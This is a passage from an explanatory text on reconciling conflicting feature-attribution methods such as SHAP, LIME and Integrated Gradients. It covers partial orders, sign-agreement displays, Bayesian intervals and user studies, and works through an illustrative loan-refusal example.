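Some conflicts remain after every check on the output, the reference and the number of samples. A bank can still describe the affected decision accurately if it separates the findings on which all its attribution methods agree from those on which they conflict. Averaging hides that difference because it produces a complete ranking whether the methods nearly agree or contradict one another.

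### Ranking features only where every explanation agrees

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, rank one feature above another only if every explanation does. They designed the rule for Rashomon sets, in which equally good models can explain the same prediction differently, and it has three steps:

1. Check that every model puts the prediction on the same side of its average prediction. It makes no sense to ask why a score is high if some of the models consider it low.
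2. Drop every feature whose sign differs between models.
3. Rank feature $i$ above feature $k$ only if $|\phi_i(h,x)| \ge |\phi_k(h,x)|$ for every model $h$ in the set.

The result is a partial order, meaning a ranking that leaves some pairs of features without an order.

A complete ranking can place one feature above another when the two are equally important. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on simulated data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ played the same role, $x_3$ had a smaller effect and $x_4$ had none. For one input with equal values on all four features, the average SHAP values were 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, so averaging ranked $x_2$ first. Four of the networks also ranked $x_2$ first, but the fifth, which was the second most accurate, ranked $x_1$ first. Because of this disagreement, the partial order left the pair unranked. It put both features above $x_3$,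 as all five networks did, and dropped $x_4$ because the networks disagreed on the sign of its attribution.

Laberge and colleagues give two reasons for requiring unanimity, which may seem too strict because one model out of 1,000 can block a finding. First, unanimous comparisons can never form a cycle, unlike the majorities among methods D, E and F earlier. Second, the dissenting model is still a good model, because every model in the set meets the accuracy requirement.

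### Houses, risk scores and incomes

A Rashomon set can contain infinitely many models, so Laberge and colleagues look for the most extreme attributions in the set instead of checking each model. For random forests, they train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that contains at least a certain number of them. Suppose there are only four trees, which score the feature debt at −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and +0.2, and a forest needs at least three. The highest score any such forest can give debt is the average of the top three, about −0.03, so all the forests agree that the sign is negative.

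They measure how much the rule settles by the share of possible findings that remain. With $d$ features, the possible findings are $d$ signs and the rankings of $d(d-1)/2$ pairs. A looser accuracy requirement admits more models, which can lower the share but cannot raise it.

In the first experiment, additive models predicted the prices of 1,446 houses from 15 features, and the set included models with up to about $200 more error than the best one. For a house that sold for $466,000, every model ranked overall quality first, but the order of three other important features, including garage size, varied between models. For the cheapest house, the best-fitting model gave the lack of a garage a negative attribution, but other models in the set gave it a positive one, so the rule dropped it.

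The models in the second experiment imitated COMPAS risk scores, which run from 1 to 10. The experiment compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, who scored 6, with a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences, who scored 3. The best-fitting model attributed part of the difference to race. Other models with a loss at most 2% higher gave race the opposite sign, but all of them ranked age first. These results do not rule out that COMPAS uses race, because the imitations had seven features and COMPAS uses 137.

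The third experiment used random forests on the Adult income data. The set contained every forest with at least 798 of the 1,000 trees, which kept the error rate at or below 17%, about three percentage points above the best. The rule settled 54% of the possible findings. For one high earner, all the forests ranked education first and marital status second, but they disagreed on the order of age, occupation and working hours.

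For a woman with a low predicted income, gender's attribution was close to zero in every forest. Laberge and colleagues (2021) suggest that a company could use this in court to argue that none of its models relied on her gender. That argument goes too far because the result covers one person and other features can carry the same information as gender. The dataset's relationship feature, for example, includes the values "husband" and "wife".

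The experiments show that requiring unanimity can still leave a useful number of findings. They did not test whether those findings were more faithful or whether people understood the diagrams. The technique for finding extreme attributions works only for additive models, kernel regression and random forests, so a bank with a neural network would have to train and compare a limited number of models instead.

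### Applying the rule to different methods

Applying the same rule to several attribution methods on one model is simpler, because the bank only has to compare a few lists. Instead of the first step, it compares the sums of the SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores, as described earlier.

Unlike averaging, the rule compares features only within each method's own list, so the scores need no common scale. Adding an exact copy of a method also doesn't change the result, whereas in the earlier averages it was enough to decide the winner.

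The main weakness is that methods have no equivalent of the accuracy requirement. A model must predict well to be in a Rashomon set, but a method that disagrees with the others may simply be bad. A method that ranked features at random would contradict each settled pair half the time. A bank that wanted to obscure an awkward finding could add such a method and report that the evidence was mixed. Banks should therefore remove any method that fails a randomisation check or Sarpong and Commey's protocol, then choose from the rest before seeing their scores.

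For the loan, the rule gives these results:

| Pair | A ranks higher | B ranks higher | C ranks higher | Mean magnitude | Partial order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt | Income | Debt | Debt | Debt | Disputed |
| Income, late payments | Income | Income | Late payments | Income | Disputed |
| Income, account age | Income | Income | Income | Income | Income |
| Debt, late payments | Debt | Debt | Late payments | Debt | Disputed |
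| Debt, account age | Debt | Debt | Debt | Debt | Debt |
| Late payments, account age | Late payments | Account age | Late payments | Late payments | Disputed |

All three methods agree on only two of the six pairs, ranking both income and debt above account age. The complete ranking from the mean (debt, income, late payments, account age) always preserves such agreements, because a feature with a larger magnitude in every list also has a larger mean. But it also orders the other four pairs, each in a way that one of the three methods contradicts.

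Even the two settled pairs are weak evidence by themselves, because three random rankings would agree on 1.5 of the six pairs on average. Rankings can also agree because they share the same errors.

If the bank applied the rule strictly, it would remove late payments from the explanation, because B gives them a positive sign. That would be a mistake here, since C gives late payments a score of −0.60, the largest in magnitude in any of the lists. A reader who saw only the other three features would not learn that late payments might be the main reason for the refusal. The bank should keep features with disputed signs and label them as disputed.

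### Colouring features by sign

A simpler display shows only whether two methods agree on each feature's sign. Roy, Laberge and colleagues (2022), in *Why Don't XAI Techniques Agree?*, developed one for models that predict which software files contain defects. As Pirie and colleagues describe it, the display colours each of the most important features green if LIME and SHAP give it the same sign and red if they don't. Pirie and colleagues object that this doesn't settle the disputes, but it does show a developer where they are.

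For the loan, comparing A with B would show income, debt and account age in green and late payments in red. Comparing A with C would show all four features in green, although A's main feature is income and C's is late payments. A bank would also need different colours, because an applicant could easily think a red feature counted against them.

*XMENTOR* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and BreakDown in defect prediction. BreakDown adds up the effects of features in a single order instead of averaging over many orders. When two methods shared a top feature, they disagreed about its rank far more often than about its sign. SHAP and BreakDown agreed most, probably because both methods' scores have to add up to the prediction. LIME and BreakDown agreed least, though only slightly less than LIME and SHAP. A display of signs therefore leaves out disagreements about rank, the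 most frequent kind, but it doesn't present a disputed order as settled.

XMENTOR, a plugin for the code editor VS Code, combines the three methods into one list. It first looks for features on which all three agree. If that leaves too few, it accepts the majority's sign. In the published seven-feature example, only three features have the same sign under every method, and one of those has a score of zero under all three. The majority rule adds back three others, so the methods disagree on the signs of three of the five features in the final list. One listed feature has a score of zero under two of the three methods. The default view hides these conflicts, but developers can hover over a feature to see how consistent it is, or switch to the separate explanations.

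### Intervals within one method

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP report an interval around each score. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, set out the calculation. Like LIME, BayesLIME fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, but it treats the scores as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. The model's output for a copy $z$ is

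$$f(z)=z^{\top}\phi+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right),$$

so copies far from the applicant, which have a small weight $\pi_x(z)$, count as noisier. If the rows of $Z$ are the copies, $W$ holds their weights and $y$ holds the model's outputs, the estimated scores are

$$\hat\phi=VZ^{\top}Wy,\qquad V=(Z^{\top}WZ+I)^{-1}.$$

The width of feature $i$'s interval is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{V_{ii}}$. Suppose there is one feature, coded −1 or 1, each copy has weight 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The 95% interval is then about ±0.10 with 99 copies and ±0.05 with 399. BayesSHAP applies the same idea to KernelSHAP.

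Chugh and colleagues try to narrow the intervals with fewer copies. Their method, EAGLE, repeatedly picks the copies with the largest $\pi_x(z)\,z^{\top}Vz$, which are close to the applicant and in directions where the scores are still uncertain. Its explanations were more reproducible than those from several versions of LIME, including BayesLIME. However, each new copy adds less information than the last, and their guarantee assumes that the model is linear near the applicant, apart from random noise.

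Such intervals are especially useful for LIME. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* reran LIME and SHAP on the same cases and found that LIME's attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

More samples narrow the interval around one method's estimate, but they do not reconcile methods that estimate different quantities. Suppose A gives income a score of 0.50 ± 0.02 and C gives it 0.15 ± 0.02. Both estimates are precise, and a longer run would make the conflict clearer. But if B's score for late payments is 0.10 ± 0.15, the interval includes zero, so the sign is uncertain. Twenty-five times as many samples would reduce the margin to about 0.03 and probably show whether B contradicts the other two. It therefore makes sense to calculate intervals before calling anything disputed.

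A narrow interval also does not show that a method is faithful. If the model's output bends sharply near the applicant, BayesLIME can estimate the best straight line precisely even though no straight line describes the model well.

Other intervals describe uncertainty about the model. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) separates claims of importance that hold at a chosen level of uncertainty from those that do not, and compares its intervals with how much attributions vary when the model is retrained on resampled data. Like the reliability score for equally accurate models, these intervals are more useful for studying borrowers in general than for explaining why one bank refused a loan.

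A bank could also draw a bar from the lowest to the highest score from any method, such as 0.15 to 0.50 for income. The bar would look like a confidence interval, but it has no probability attached, and adding another method could extend it. The bank should label it, for example, "range across three methods".

### What people do with combined and uncertain explanations

People seem to like combined explanations. Roy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 42 people, mostly academics and software engineers, of whom 37 installed the XMENTOR plugin. Of those 37, 32 chose the combined explanation as their default view and 11 valued seeing the combined and separate explanations side by side (they could choose more than one answer). Thirty-four agreed that the combined view increased their trust. Some still wanted the separate results for unusual bugs.

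Roy and colleagues asked for opinions and did not test whether anyone found more defects. Their survey explained how the algorithm reduces disagreement before asking respondents to confirm that it did, which may have encouraged favourable answers. Higher trust is a mixed result because the tool's default view can hide conflicting signs. The researchers also had the language model GPT-5 rate the explanations on a five-point scale. The combined version scored slightly higher than the others for completeness and relevance, but lower than SHAP for clarity (3.75 against 3.81).

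Displays of uncertainty can work, but people often misread them. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants trusted the more certain of two models more, as they should have. Some found the numbers or pictures unclear, and participants who did not know how AI systems learn were uncomfortable with both. *FINCH* (2025) studied a tool for plotting interactions between features. Its users were all very experienced in machine learning, but they were at first confused about what "uncertainty" referred to, and one took it to mean uncertainty about the prediction. A loan report should therefore say "the methods disagree about late payments" instead of giving late payments an "uncertainty score".

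An explanation can be useful to someone who does not fully understand it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should provide under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Several found SHAP plots confusing or of limited use, but considered them partly suitable for contesting a decision because customers would know where to inquire further. A list of disputed features could likewise show an applicant which part of the decision to question.

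*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) uses disagreement differently, by showing people an explanation from a second model that makes the opposite prediction. The aim is to reduce overreliance, defined as how often people follow the first model when it is wrong. A dissenting explanation gives a loan officer an argument for approval, whereas A, B and C all explain the same refusal. Overreliance would also suit a test of disputed attributions, since it measures decisions instead of preferences. No published study seems to have tested whether people decide better when they can see which attributions of a single prediction are in dispute.

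### When too little is settled

Reporting only what all the methods support may leave very little to report. If rankings were random, three methods would agree on the order of 25% of feature pairs, five on about 6% and ten on 0.2%. Real methods agree more often, but adding a method can only remove findings. A loan officer who gets a page of disputes may ignore it and use a favourite method, as many of the practitioners in the study by Krishna and colleagues did. Two or three methods that answer the bank's question in different ways are more useful than ten.

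A partial order is also not enough for a notice that must give specific reasons. In the loan example, debt is the only feature that all three methods count against the applicant, so the bank can say with some confidence that debt lowered the score. It cannot say that debt was the main reason, because method C gives late payments three times as much weight. A notice that said only that the methods disagree would give the applicant nothing to act on or correct. The bank can find the reasons by rerunning the model, as described earlier, and keep the disputed findings in its own records.

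### A report on the loan

Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should publish a ranking with the choices behind it, such as the value function and the reference. The report below does this for the running example, with SHAP as A, Integrated Gradients as B and LIME as C. The settings and test results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused. The predicted probability of repayment is 0.62 and approval requires 0.70. |
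| Question for the methods | Why does the prediction differ from the average of 0.52 for past applicants? |
| Method A | SHAP with all 16 subsets of features, an interventional value function and 500 past applicants as the background. |
| Method B | Integrated Gradients along straight lines from the same 500 applicants, averaged, with 1,000 steps per line. |
| Method C | LIME with 5,000 altered copies and each feature divided into four bins. Its scores do not have to sum to 0.10. |
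| Sampling noise | In 20 reruns with new background applicants and altered copies, no score moved by more than 0.02 and no sign or order changed. |
| Agreed | Income and account age raised the prediction and debt lowered it. Income and debt both mattered more than account age. |
| Disputed: main feature | Income under A, debt under B, late payments under C. |
| Disputed: late payments | −0.15 under A, +0.10 under B, −0.60 under C. |
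| Direct tests, one change each | No late payments: 0.74. Half the debt: 0.68. Income 10% higher: 0.64. Account two years older: 0.63. |

The direct tests measure something narrower than the attributions do, and their results depend on the size of each change. Paying off all the debt might also have raised the prediction above 0.70. The bank should therefore choose the four changes in advance and use the same ones for every applicant.

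Under that rule, the letter to the applicant can give late payments as the first reason and debt as the second. The bank keeps B's +0.10 in its records because it may reveal a fault that this test missed. Integrated Gradients measures the model's response to each feature along a path from past applicants to this one, so a positive score suggests that the model rewards late payments somewhere on that path. An auditor would want to know which applicants benefit.
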